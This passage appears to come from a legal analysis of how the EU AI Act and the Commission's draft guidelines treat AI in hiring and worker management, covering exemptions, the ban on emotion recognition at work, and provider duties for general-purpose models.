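The Commission treats the outcome as termination because the tutor can no longer accept lessons. It is less clear whether the first suspension counts as termination. Termination in the strict sense is final, but a temporary removal may materially change the terms of work, and long or frequent suspensions may have much the same effect as termination. This makes little difference for this platform, because the score also evaluates performance, which is a separate ground in point 4(b).

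The high-risk rules apply only if the software is an AI system. If it just uses weights and a threshold that people chose, the rules do not cover it, even though the tutors could lose their accounts in the same way.

### Allocating tasks

Task assignments affect workers' careers as well as their daily work. The European Commission notes that complex, visible or well-paid tasks can lead to promotion, while repetitive ones can prevent it. It gives the example of a law firm whose system scores junior lawyers on billed hours, speed, responsiveness to emails and participation in voluntary activities, then uses the scores to distribute client work.

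For example, a shift scheduler for a retail or logistics company ranks workers for each slot using data on their punctuality, missed shifts, acceptance of offered shifts, and ratings from customers and managers. It assigns the most important shifts to the workers at the top. Workers further down get less important shifts and possibly fewer of them, with lower variable pay and less predictable hours. Declining a "priority offer" lowers a worker's ranking.

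This scheduler falls within point 4(b) because it evaluates workers and allocates tasks based on the evaluation. The Commission rules out any exemption, since the results affect pay and possibly progression. The design also resembles Deliveroo's old booking system, in which riders lost points for striking. A worker who refuses priority shifts because of a disability or childcare could similarly lose income under this scheduler. High-risk status alone does not prohibit such a scheduler.

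The point does not cover allocation systems that use only objective, external facts that the work requires. Such a system may assign forklift work to people with a forklift permit, or schedule workers for the hours they have entered as available. It may generally also send a delivery to the nearest courier. A system that gives fewer delivery slots to couriers who accept fewer offers is covered, because an acceptance rate is a record of behaviour.

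Location is clearly different from acceptance rate when it means where a courier is at noon. The difference is less clear when a system uses home addresses, which may follow ethnic lines. The Commission accepts this and says that an objective criterion cannot be a proxy for nationality or ethnicity. Availability can also be hard to separate from behaviour. A system that follows a courier's request not to be offered work on Fridays uses a fact about availability, but one that learns from past refusals that the courier seldom works on Fridays uses behaviour. Only the second system would be high-risk, even if both produced the same rota.

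A system that makes suggestions can also fall outside the high-risk category if ignoring them has no consequences. The Commission gives the example of a food delivery app that tells couriers where it expects high demand. Couriers may go elsewhere without a penalty or reduced access to work, and the platform keeps no specific record of who followed the advice. If the platform began to keep such a record and used it to rank couriers, this reason for not classing the system as high-risk would no longer apply.

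### Monitoring and evaluating workers

Although point 4(b) says "monitor and evaluate", the European Commission considers either activity sufficient. Recital 57 supports this reading because it refers to "monitoring or evaluation". A system that systematically records how fast warehouse staff work is therefore covered even if it doesn't score them or affect their pay.

Performance includes the amount and quality of work, such as deliveries per hour or customer feedback. Behaviour is wider and can include punctuality, compliance with workplace rules, contact with colleagues and involvement with trade unions. The Commission adds that other laws may forbid such monitoring.

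The draft excludes systems that an employer uses only to meet an outside legal obligation or to protect health and safety or property. A camera that detects a tired driver and sounds an alarm would be excluded, but it would count as high-risk if the employer also used the number of alarms in the driver's annual review.

Whether a tool is high-risk also depends on who receives its alerts. Software that warns a clerk who is about to send a file to the wrong customer supports the work and is not high-risk, provided it warns only the clerk and its maker did not design it to press people into working faster. If it also notifies the clerk's manager, it no longer meets the Commission's condition, because the manager can use the warnings to judge the clerk. Likewise, a tool that compares a salesperson's results with the company average stays outside the point as long as only the salesperson sees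 the comparison.

One notification setting can therefore decide whether a vendor's product needs a full conformity assessment. The distinction is still a good one, since a mistake that only the clerk knows about can hardly lead to dismissal. It would be stronger if the Commission also dealt with stored alerts, because a manager who receives no notifications could learn just as much by opening the log at the end of the month.

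### Criticism of the draft

*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, argues that the guidelines "significantly broaden the practical scope of the high-risk rules". This is partly true for employment, because the Commission twice reads "and" as "or" and includes websites where consumers choose tradespeople. But much of the breadth comes from the Act itself. The words "in particular" in point 4(a) show that the three named uses are only examples, and the title of point 4 mentions self-employment.

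The Commission has also narrowed the text in places. It excludes monitoring for safety and alerts that only the worker sees, although nothing in point 4(b) does so. These limits are reasonable if the aim is to catch systems that affect careers, but they appear in a non-binding document, and a court could read the point more literally against an employer that relies on them.

Another complaint is that the draft does not settle how much influence is enough. Secure Privacy reports that the law firm DLA Piper found "material influence" difficult to judge for support tools that filter applicants or drive outcomes at scale. It gives the example of a ranking tool that an employer might use on five applicants or fifty thousand. The Commission places ranking within point 4(a) regardless of the number of applicants, so this example is easier to classify than some others.

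CV summaries are harder to classify. Many language models can reduce a four-page CV to three sentences without giving a score. The Commission says that software may be outside the high-risk class if it merely presents facts, such as an "unaltered employment history". A summary alters that history by leaving parts out, and a recruiter with 1,000 applications may read nothing else. Two lawyers at the firm Thompson Coburn, whom Secure Privacy quotes, suggest asking whether a system is "organizing the record, or shaping the judgment", but a summary can do both. Secure Privacy adds that the Commission resolves genuine doubt in favour of the high-risk class, so a vendor would be wise to prepare for the full duties.

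The Commission has said that the final version will reflect feedback from the consultation. It also says on the page accompanying the draft that it may update the examples over time.

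## Tasks exempt from the rules and practices banned at work

The AI Act's list of high-risk employment uses covers some software that does only minor tasks, such as booking interviews. Article 6(3) lets the provider treat such software as not high-risk. This exemption will matter only from 2 December 2027, when the high-risk duties begin. Article 5 bans a few practices, including inferring workers' emotions, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

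### How the exemption works

Under Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, a provider can apply Article 6(3) in five steps:

1. Decide whether the system has a use listed in Annex III, point 4. If not, it needs no exemption and the provider has nothing to register.
2. Decide whether the system profiles people. If it does, it is always high-risk.
3. Decide whether the system meets at least one of four conditions. It must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a finished human activity, detect patterns in past decisions, or perform a preparatory task for an assessment.
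4. Check that the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, either alone or together with software linked to it.
5. Document the assessment and register the system before selling it or putting it into service.

The article mentions profiling last, but it makes sense to check it early because it overrides the four conditions.

According to the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, a system materially influences a decision if it affects the substance of the decision-making, and thereby the outcome. The provider must interpret the four conditions narrowly and with material influence in mind, but it does not separately assess how risky its system is. A provider therefore cannot exempt a ranking tool by showing that it has harmed nobody, since ranking meets none of the conditions. Nor can it exempt a tool by calling it "preparatory" if the output affects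 who gets an interview.

The Commission can add or change conditions by delegated act if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if there is similar evidence that doing so is necessary to maintain protection.

### The four conditions in practice

A narrow procedural task changes how information is stored or presented without evaluating it. The European Commission cites recital 53, which gives the examples of turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting documents into categories and finding duplicates. Software may also flag an incomplete form so that the applicant can finish it, but it may not score the contents or label them "useful" or "less useful".

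A preparatory task, such as indexing or searching, comes before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. The output of a preparatory task has to be general background for the person who decides, not a recommendation or evaluation of the individual case.

The table applies the conditions to five tools. The appraisal example applies the general rule, and the other four follow the Commission's examples.

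| Tool | Condition | Why it is exempt | What would make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview scheduling | Narrow procedural task | It matches calendars, sends reminders and arranges support such as sign language interpretation | Giving applicants with higher scores better slots |
| Licence check | Narrow procedural task | It compares a licence with an official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" | Rejecting unconfirmed applicants without a manual check |
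| Searchable CV database | Preparatory task | It organises information from CVs so that recruiters can search it | Ordering the results by suitability |
| Polishing a finished appraisal | Improving finished human work | It corrects the language and keeps the manager's assessment | Changing the rating or the seriousness of a criticism |
| Audit of past hiring | Detecting patterns in past decisions | It examines completed decisions using anonymised data | Assessing applicants who are still waiting for a decision |

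The CV database is the hardest of these to tell apart from a high-risk tool. Software that searches CV databases and social media for possible candidates is high-risk because it produces a shortlist, but a recruiter who searches an exempt database for "forklift permit" also gets a short list of names. The Commission seems unsure how to classify the database, because its draft describes it as a narrow procedural task but cites the lettered point of the article that covers preparatory tasks.

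The two examples are compatible if the test is whether the recruiter or the software judges applicants. A database that returns every CV containing the recruiter's search term does not assess applicants, but software that decides which CVs are similar enough to the request, or lists the best matches first, has begun to do so. Search tools built on language models often work by similarity, so calling a tool "search" may not be enough to exempt it. Even a plain database can harm an applicant, for instance if the model fails to recognise a foreign forklift permit and the CV is left out of the results. The Commission accepts that exempt systems may still carry some risk.

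The manager must have finished assessing the worker and reached a result before the software improves the appraisal. The Commission notes that the legislature chose the word "improve" rather than "review", and says that the change must not affect anyone's rights or legal or economic position. Correcting the grammar of "was sometimes late" is harmless, but rewriting it as "has a persistent problem with punctuality" could keep the worker from being promoted. If the manager types only "good, sometimes late" and a language model writes the rest, there is hardly any finished work to improve, and the model has to make up part of the assessment.

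The condition for detecting patterns gives software a more substantial role, since its findings may lead someone to reconsider a decision. Three limits apply:

- A person must have completed the original assessment.
- The software may compare that assessment with earlier ones, but may not derive criteria from them and propose a new assessment.
- Nobody may change the outcome without a proper human review, which has to consider the original evidence as well as the software's findings.

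The Commission says the system should give information about each discrepancy, because a tool that reports only "unusual decision" would be a poor basis for such a review.

### Why profiling defeats the exemption

The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or health. An AI system always processes data automatically, and CVs consist largely of personal data, so whether a hiring system profiles people usually depends on whether it evaluates them.

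The European Commission says that such an evaluation always includes some form of prediction, assessment or judgement. Whether sorting people by age or sex counts as profiling depends on the purpose. Counting how many applicants hold a forklift permit is not profiling, but the logistics firm's software does profile applicants if it uses their job histories to estimate how long each would stay.

This rule is stricter than the test of material influence. A tool that gives each applicant a reliability score remains high-risk even if recruiters only glance at the score. A vendor can rarely know how much weight its customers will give the score, which helps justify the rule even though it may seem excessive for a score that nobody uses.

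Profiling recruiters also makes a hiring system high-risk. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's earlier hiring decisions while recruitment is still under way, and also profiles the interviewers by evaluating their personal characteristics. Without the profiling, it might be exempt as a system that detects patterns.

The audit in the table avoids this problem because it uses anonymised data and does not assess identifiable recruiters or applicants. A small employer may find that difficult. If the logistics firm has two recruiters, anyone there who reads that "recruiter B" hires fewer women than "recruiter A" will soon work out who each one is.

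### Can a CV summary be exempt?

The draft's recruitment examples don't include a tool that summarises CVs, although this is an obvious use of a language model. Suppose an applicant's CV shows twelve years of warehouse work and two years spent caring for a parent. One summary might read "twelve years of warehouse experience", and another "warehouse worker with a two-year career break". Both are accurate, but a recruiter in a hurry may invite the applicant to interview after reading the first summary and not after reading the second.

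The argument for exempting the tool is that a summary changes only how information is presented. The European Commission says that a narrow procedural task can include changing the format, structure or presentation of data, and recital 53 lists "processing" among preparatory tasks. The tool gives no score or recommendation, and the recruiter can open the full CV and alone decides whether the applicant is suitable. On this reading, a summary differs little from an entry in the exempt CV database, and a tool that only shortens text does not profile anyone.

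The case against exempting such a summary is that the model has to choose what to leave out. If it keeps the warehouse work and omits the evening course, it has sorted the contents into more and less useful, which is the kind of value judgement that the Commission excludes from narrow procedural tasks. The omissions can also affect the substance of the decision, because a recruiter cannot weigh a qualification that is missing from the summary. If the vendor instructs the model to summarise the experience relevant to the vacancy, the model has to compare the applicant with the job. The Commission names that comparison as a reason to treat a system as high-risk, and it probably amounts to profiling as well.

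The second reading is stronger for most summaries written in free text, especially since the Commission wants the exemption interpreted narrowly. But a tool that copies the same fields from every CV, such as employers, dates, qualifications and licences, has a good claim to be exempt if it omits no entries and adds no adjectives, because the model has little room to choose what to include.

A general summary written without reference to the vacancy falls between these cases. The vendor could argue that recruiters use it only to navigate the full CV. Human involvement can help to show that a task is preparatory, but an instruction to read every CV would be weak evidence if the vendor advertised that recruiters would no longer have to. The vendor could also test the claim by asking some recruiters to shortlist from summaries and others from the full CVs. If the two groups regularly chose different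 people, the vendor would struggle to argue that the summaries had no material influence.

The Commission assesses linked programs as a single system, so a module that extracts fields from CVs may be exempt when sold alone but not when it feeds a ranking tool.

### Self-assessment and registration

The provider decides whether its system is exempt, and no authority has to approve the decision. If the provider is right, neither it nor the employer has to meet the duties for high-risk systems. The GDPR and other laws still apply.

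The provider must document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service. According to the European Commission, the document should describe the intended purpose and explain why the system has a listed use, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. This might take a page or two for the interview scheduler. The provider of the CV summariser would find it hardest to explain why the system does not profile anyone.

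The provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which led to the 2026 amendment, would have dropped this registration. The European Parliament and Council kept it, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. The entry must still give the provider's contact details, the product's name, purpose and market status, and the condition the provider relies on. It no longer needs a short summary of the reasons or a list of the member states where the product is available.

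This was a poor choice of what to cut, because the provider has to write down its reasons anyway and a short summary would have taken little extra work. Without one, a rejected applicant or trade union can see that a vendor considers its CV summariser "preparatory", but not why. The database still has some use. The Commission encourages employers to check it before they buy a product, and an authority could use it to find hiring tools that rely on a doubtful condition and then request the full assessments. An employer could also ask the vendor for a copy of the assessment before signing a contract.

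National market surveillance authorities can re-examine the classification and order the provider to bring the system into compliance. They can also impose penalties if a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But this check comes after the product is on sale and depends on someone noticing that the provider's description does not match what the product does.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

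Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer a person's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose, and using it, so an employer can break the law as well as a vendor.

An employer cannot make a banned practice lawful by adding safeguards. The European Commission says that if a system meets the conditions of both a ban and a high-risk use, the ban applies. The exemption for older high-risk systems does not override the bans in Article 5. An employer that bought an emotion-reading camera in 2023 has therefore been barred from using it on staff since February 2025, unless the medical or safety exception applies.

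Whether a system falls under the ban on inferring emotions at work often depends on whether it uses biometric data, although Article 5(1)(f) does not mention such data. The Commission reads the article as a ban on emotion recognition systems in the workplace, which the Act defines as systems that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. A court could instead read the article literally and apply it to emotions inferred from any data, including text.

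The AI Act defines biometric data as data resulting from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice, gait, eye movements, heartbeat or typing rhythm. This definition is broader than the GDPR's because the data need not allow anyone to identify the person. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the ban by showing that its software measures only the pitch of a voice and cannot recognise the speaker.

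The medical and safety exception depends on why someone uses the system. It could cover software that detects panic in a crane operator's voice and stops the crane. It would be unlikely to cover a dashboard of staff stress levels that a manager uses to plan workloads, even if the vendor described it as a wellbeing product. Systems within the exception are still high-risk under Annex III's separate entry for emotion recognition, and the employer must tell the people exposed to them.

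### Interviews, calls and written messages

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, quoted in its draft on classification, interpret "workplace" broadly. The term includes any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks assigned by their employer or by an organisation they are affiliated to, for example as self-employed workers, so it covers a home office with a webcam.

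The ban probably covers video interviews, although this wording leaves some doubt because a job applicant has no employer yet. The Act refers to "the areas of workplace", which is wider than the workplace. The Commission also presents the ban and the high-risk rules together as protection for workers when AI takes over managerial tasks, and it counts recruitment among those tasks. It would also be odd if an employer could analyse a person's nervousness before hiring them but not afterwards.

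Whether a video interview tool is banned depends on what it extracts from the recording. Software that transcribes the answers and scores their content does not infer emotions, so it is high-risk but not banned. Software that uses facial expressions or tone of voice to rate an applicant's enthusiasm infers an emotion from biometric data, so it falls under the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work. The ban would still apply if the rating were labeled "engagement".

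The distinction is harder to apply to models that process audio directly. If a vendor first converts speech to text and deletes the recording, the scoring model receives no information about tone of voice. A model that processes the audio directly may respond to both words and tone, and its maker may not be able to tell how much each contributed. Instructing the model to ignore emotions would be weak evidence that it ignores them.

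Call-centre software that detects anger in an employee's voice is banned unless it serves a medical or safety purpose. The Commission classes emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools as high-risk rather than banned, and this includes detecting anger in the voice of a customer who calls from home. A call centre that wants to analyse only its customers would need to separate their voices from the employees' in each recording. If it also used the customers' anger to rate its employees, the system would be high-risk under point 4(b) too, because it would evaluate their performance. Measuring how long employees speak or how often they interrupt would still be monitoring, though it would not infer an emotion.

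The Commission interprets the ban on inferring emotions at work as generally not covering written messages. It says that software that infers emotions from typed text to determine an article's tone does not use biometric data. The same reasoning would apply to software that estimates employees' frustration from their emails. If the software used the speed and rhythm of their typing instead, it would rely on biometric data and the ban would apply.

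This boundary makes some sense, because people have less control over their faces and voices than over their words, and a ban on all analysis of tone in text could prohibit an ordinary summary of a staff survey. But it leaves a large gap, since a language model that reads everything a worker writes for a year may reveal as much about their mood as a camera would. Such a system would normally be high-risk because it monitors behaviour, and it could not be exempt if it profiled individuals, but the duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027.

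### Other bans and the question of personality

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to categorise people individually and infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. A tool that guesses an applicant's religion from a photograph is therefore illegal. The ban does not cover a tool that guesses religion from a surname, because a name is not biometric data, but rejecting the applicant because of their presumed religion would still be direct discrimination. Age and sex are not on the list, so this provision does not ban estimating an applicant's age from a photograph.

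The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) applies to private employers as well as public authorities. It covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on personal or personality characteristics. The ban applies only if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one where the data came from. An employer that rejected warehouse applicants for a low score built from years of neighbours' complaints would seriously risk breaking the ban. A score for missed shifts that affects later shifts at the same firm uses data from the same context, so whether the ban applied would depend on whether the consequences were proportionate.

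The AI Act does not ban all inference of personality, although these provisions are often read that way. A personality trait such as conscientiousness is neither an emotion nor one of the attributes listed in Article 5(1)(g). The ban on social scoring covers evaluations of personality only if they lead to the kinds of treatment described above. The Commission also mentions "cognitive, social and emotional competencies" among the data that a high-risk ranking tool may process, which would make little sense if every assessment of character were illegal.

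A test that rates applicants' conscientiousness from their written answers is high-risk, and because it profiles them, it can never be exempt. It may also predict performance poorly or discriminate against disabled applicants, but neither problem brings it under Article 5's bans. If software instead rates applicants as "agreeable" by first detecting happiness in their faces, the ban on inferring emotions at work applies to that first step.

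Article 5(1)(d) may also make one kind of personality test illegal. It bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits. The wording is not limited to the police, so an employer that used personality alone to predict which applicants would steal from its warehouse might violate the ban. It is uncertain how far the ban extends to ordinary employers, but a vendor would be unwise to advertise such a test as a way to predict theft.

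## Who is responsible when a general-purpose language model is used in hiring

When an employer uses a general-purpose language model to assess applicants, the AI Act may impose duties on the laboratory that trained the model, the company that built a system on it, and the employer. The high-risk duties fall on the system's provider and the employer. Who counts as the provider often depends on whether the company that built the system offered it for hiring or someone else later gave it that purpose.

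### The model, the system and the use

A language model cannot screen applicants without other software. It needs at least an interface, and usually instructions, filters and access to files. Together with the model, these make up a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs GPT models.

Article 53 sets out the duties of the model's maker, which must write two sets of documents. One is a technical file for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which can request it. This file covers how the maker trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. The other set is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must help them understand what the model can and cannot do and comply with their own duties. Under Annex XII, it has to include:

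- the tasks the model is meant for and the types of system it can go into
- the maker's acceptable use policy
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of the training data.

The vendor of a ranking tool will probably not be able to learn from the Article 53 documents whether the model scores CVs with Moroccan and Flemish names the same way. Annex XII does not require tests of particular uses, and the evaluation results go into the file for the authorities, not the one for the vendor. The vendor therefore has to test its own product. An employer that buys the finished tool has no right to the Article 53 documents, but the system's provider should give it the instructions for use that Article 13 requires.

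### When a system for everything counts as a hiring tool

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use "for which that system is intended by the provider", as specified in its sales material and other documents. A company that advertises its assistant for "any task" has specified very little. In paragraph 12 of the general principles in its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission says that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does "not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", high-risk uses are part of its intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk.

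The Commission says this applies in particular where high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. Most current chatbots can rank CVs, so most would meet this condition. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough to exclude hiring if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it. The provider must state the limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

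The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says that paragraph 12 of the guidelines effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. It adds that many makers of general-purpose AI explicitly mention uses such as human resources and recruitment in their marketing. The briefing also says that the user of such a system defines its intended purpose. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12) of the Act, which defines intended purpose by the provider's intention. However, a user who gives the system a new purpose may become its provider under Article 25.

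BSA, a trade association for software companies, asked the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses and keep intended purpose as the test. The Act's text gives this objection some support. Article 3(13) defines predictable uses outside the intended purpose separately, as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a foreseeable use is not necessarily an intended one. Article 25 also mentions general-purpose systems that have not been classified as high-risk, which shows that the legislature expected some not to be.

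The definition of intended purpose also supports the Commission, because it includes sales material. A company that advertises an assistant for all office work has offered it for recruitment too, even if it never mentions recruitment. Without paragraph 12, a company could avoid duties by describing its system vaguely instead of precisely. General-purpose systems can still avoid the high-risk class if their makers consistently exclude high-risk uses. Deleting the sentence on foreseeability would bring the draft closer to the Act, but it would change less than BSA might hope, because the rule on broad presentation would remain.

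### What a usage policy can exclude

A usage policy lists what a company's customers may and may not do with its model or system. If the final guidelines keep paragraph 12, small differences in a policy's wording could determine who is responsible for a shortlist of candidates. The table shows how the draft guidelines would apply to a widely marketed chatbot under five possible policies.

| Policy on hiring | Likely position of the chatbot's maker | Likely position of an employer that ranks applicants with it |
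|---|---|---|
| Does not mention hiring | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
| Allows hiring uses if a person reviews the results | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
| Bans only fully automated hiring decisions | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
| Bans all use in recruitment, and all other materials agree | Provider of a system that is not high-risk because of recruitment | Possibly the new provider, as well as the deployer |
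| Bans all use in recruitment, but advertisements show the chatbot choosing applicants | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |

Requiring human review works against the chatbot's maker because it shows that the maker expects customers to use the chatbot in hiring, and a human reviewer does not change a system's classification. Banning all use in hiring protects the maker best, but it loses recruiters as customers. To keep them while protecting itself, a company could exclude hiring from its general assistant and sell a separate recruitment product that meets the high-risk requirements.

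It is unclear what an effective ban requires. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) calls for guidance on where providers should state such restrictions and whether they need to back them with technical safeguards. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, published the paper in a series that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. Refusing every request that mentions a CV would be a crude safeguard, because it would also stop jobseekers from using the model to improve their own.

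### How an employer or vendor becomes a provider

From December 2027, Article 25(1) will make a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party the provider of a high-risk employment system in three situations:

- **New name:** It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency that sells a vendor's ranking tool under the agency's brand would be an example. The two companies can agree in a contract to divide the duties differently.
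- **Substantial modification:** It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- **New purpose:** It gives a system from outside the high-risk class a new intended purpose, such as ranking applicants, that brings it into that class. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems.

Schnurr illustrates substantial modification with a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses the tool to evaluate employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a function that analyses applicants' videos. These changes would probably be a substantial modification if the vendor had not foreseen them in its conformity assessment. The retailer would then become the provider and need a new assessment.

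Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the tool to all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. None of these changes adds a function, but each could affect who gets an interview.

Schnurr points out that vendors can choose how much of the burden to take on themselves, because changes foreseen in the original assessment do not turn a customer into a provider. If a vendor offers adjustable scoring weights but assesses only the default, a customer that changes them may become a provider by accident. The vendor can protect customers from this by assessing a wide range of settings in advance. Before buying a tool, an employer should ask which settings the vendor has assessed.

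### What the original supplier still owes

When another company becomes the provider under Article 25(1), the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system. Article 25(2) still requires it to cooperate closely with the new one and give it the necessary information and reasonable technical access. The 2026 amendment made this duty more specific. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online text of the amended article, the help must include the following where relevant:

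- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted access for testing and validation.

The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Under Article 25(4), a company that supplies part of someone else's high-risk system and the provider of that system must specify in a written agreement what information, access and other help the provider needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council added AI models to the list of supplies in the amendment, so the duty now clearly covers a laboratory that sells access to its model.

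Unlike Article 25(2), Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses. Schnurr noted in June 2026 that such a supplier might therefore owe help under Article 25(4) even though Article 25(2) exempts it. The amendment, adopted in July, did not resolve this. A vendor that builds a hiring tool in breach of a laboratory's terms will struggle to get a written agreement from the laboratory, and without the laboratory's help it may be unable to show that its tool complies. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts, which Schnurr thinks could help establish a common practice.

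### A recruiter pastes 200 CVs into a chatbot

Suppose a recruiter at the Belgian logistics firm pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best twenty. If the firm lets recruiters do this, it is the deployer. If the recruiter used a private account against company rules, the firm could argue that the chatbot was not used under its authority. That argument would be weak if managers knew where the shortlist came from and invited the twenty applicants anyway.

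If the chatbot's maker advertised it for all kinds of work and did not exclude hiring, the maker is the provider of a high-risk system under the draft guidelines, and the hiring firm has only a deployer's duties. If the maker clearly and consistently excluded hiring, the firm may have changed the chatbot's purpose and become the provider. The firm would then need a risk management process, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a system whose training data it has never seen. Under Article 25(2), the maker would not have to help. Few employers could comply, so the exclusion would effectively prevent most of them from using the chatbot for hiring.

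It is unclear whether typing a request is enough to change a system's intended purpose. Schnurr says that a change of purpose does not require a technical change, but finds some everyday uses hard to classify. In one example, a company licenses a general assistant for all its staff. Its recruiters use it to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare applicants' skills and degrees, but still rank the applicants themselves. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for a change of purpose could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of proportionate regulation. The Act's separate concept of misuse also suggests that not every use outside the intended purpose creates a new provider.

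A sensible boundary would separate an employer's established practice from one person's misuse. A firm that gives its recruiters a standard prompt for ranking applicants has decided what the chatbot is for, while a recruiter who tries this once without permission has misused it. This boundary would keep firms from becoming providers by accident, but it would not help the 180 applicants whom the chatbot left out, who would have to rely on discrimination and data protection law.

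### A vendor builds a screening product on a model's API

An application programming interface (API) lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. In Schnurr's example, a recruiting tool uses an API to send a laboratory's model a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, then returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. As with the logistics firm's ranking tool, the company that built the recruiting tool is its provider, the employer is the deployer, and the laboratory is the provider of the model only.

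Schnurr reaches this result through Article 25(1), assuming the company licensed a complete general-purpose system and gave it a new purpose. If the company licensed only a model, it would still be the provider because it developed a new system. The difference matters mainly to the laboratory. If a customer repurposes a finished system, the laboratory must cooperate under Article 25(2) unless it has excluded high-risk uses. If a customer builds on a model, the laboratory must provide the documentation required by Article 53 and enter into the written agreement required by Article 25(4).

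The main uncertainty arises when the vendor replaces the model with a newer version that noticeably changes the tool's accuracy. Schnurr says this may be a substantial modification, depending on whether the original assessment anticipated the change. The vendor remains the provider either way, but may need a new assessment.

The laboratory might also change the model. Schnurr writes that the Act barely addresses how companies in the chain should tell each other about modifications, and doubts that a company with many API customers can monitor what they all do. The vendor should therefore require notice in the contract before the laboratory changes or withdraws a version, because otherwise it might discover a change only when its rankings shift.

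### An employer fine-tunes an open-weight model

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Suppose the logistics firm downloads one, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on ten years of its own applications and hiring decisions, and uses it to score new applicants. As with any tool it develops for its own use, the firm is both provider and deployer, even if it hires a consultancy to do the training.

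Fine-tuning could in theory also make the firm the provider of a new general-purpose model. Schnurr cites the Commission's 2025 guidelines, under which this may happen when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold is one third of the computing power used to train the original model. An employer training a large model on its own CVs will use far less than that.

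If it did, it could hardly rely on recital 97, which says that the duties for model providers should not apply to some models used only for internal processes. One condition is that the use does not affect people's rights, and scoring job applicants clearly affects them.

The Act is inconsistent about what the original model's maker owes the firm. Article 53 exempts makers of free and open-source models from both sets of documents, unless the model poses systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components from the written agreement, but expressly not suppliers of general-purpose models. Taken literally, this means a laboratory that offers its model as a free download would need a written agreement with every employer that builds a hiring system on it. That is hardly workable, because the laboratory may not know who they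 are. A licence accompanied by a description of the model's limits might count as the agreement, but the Act does not specify whether it would.

If the firm instead fine-tuned a vendor's finished high-risk ranking tool, the rules on substantial modification would apply. The firm would replace the vendor as provider if the vendor had not foreseen the fine-tuning in its assessment and the fine-tuning affected the tool's compliance.

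### Agents that source, screen and schedule

AI agents carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Suppose a logistics firm uses one agent to search online profiles for possible drivers, another to read their CVs and pick ten, and a third to book the interviews. The European Commission would treat the three agents as a single high-risk system, as it would other linked programs.

A procedural or preparatory function can still be exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and does not produce or shape outputs that materially influence the decision. The scheduling agent acts after candidates are chosen, so a vendor that sells it separately could argue that it is exempt. That argument would be harder to make if the agent sent the screening agent data on which applicants were slow to reply.

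If one vendor sells all three agents as a package, it is the provider of the whole system. The Commission does not explain who the provider is when an employer buys agents from three vendors and connects them. It is most likely the employer, because the employer created a combination that no vendor had offered and put it into service. The vendors of the sourcing and screening agents would remain the providers of their own products, which are high-risk even when used alone.

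BSA asked the Commission to align its passages on combined systems with Article 25. It argued that a low-risk system should not become high-risk merely because another company builds it into a complex high-risk one. This request is reasonable. The Commission wants to stop vendors from avoiding the rules by splitting up a product, and it could still stop them if whoever assembled the parts were responsible for the whole.

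A combination can also become less reliable without a substantial modification to any part. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses one system's patient risk scores as input for others. A routine update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the other systems may perform worse because their makers tested them on the old scores. Similarly, an update to the sourcing agent might bring in more people changing careers, a group the screening agent's vendor never included in its tests.

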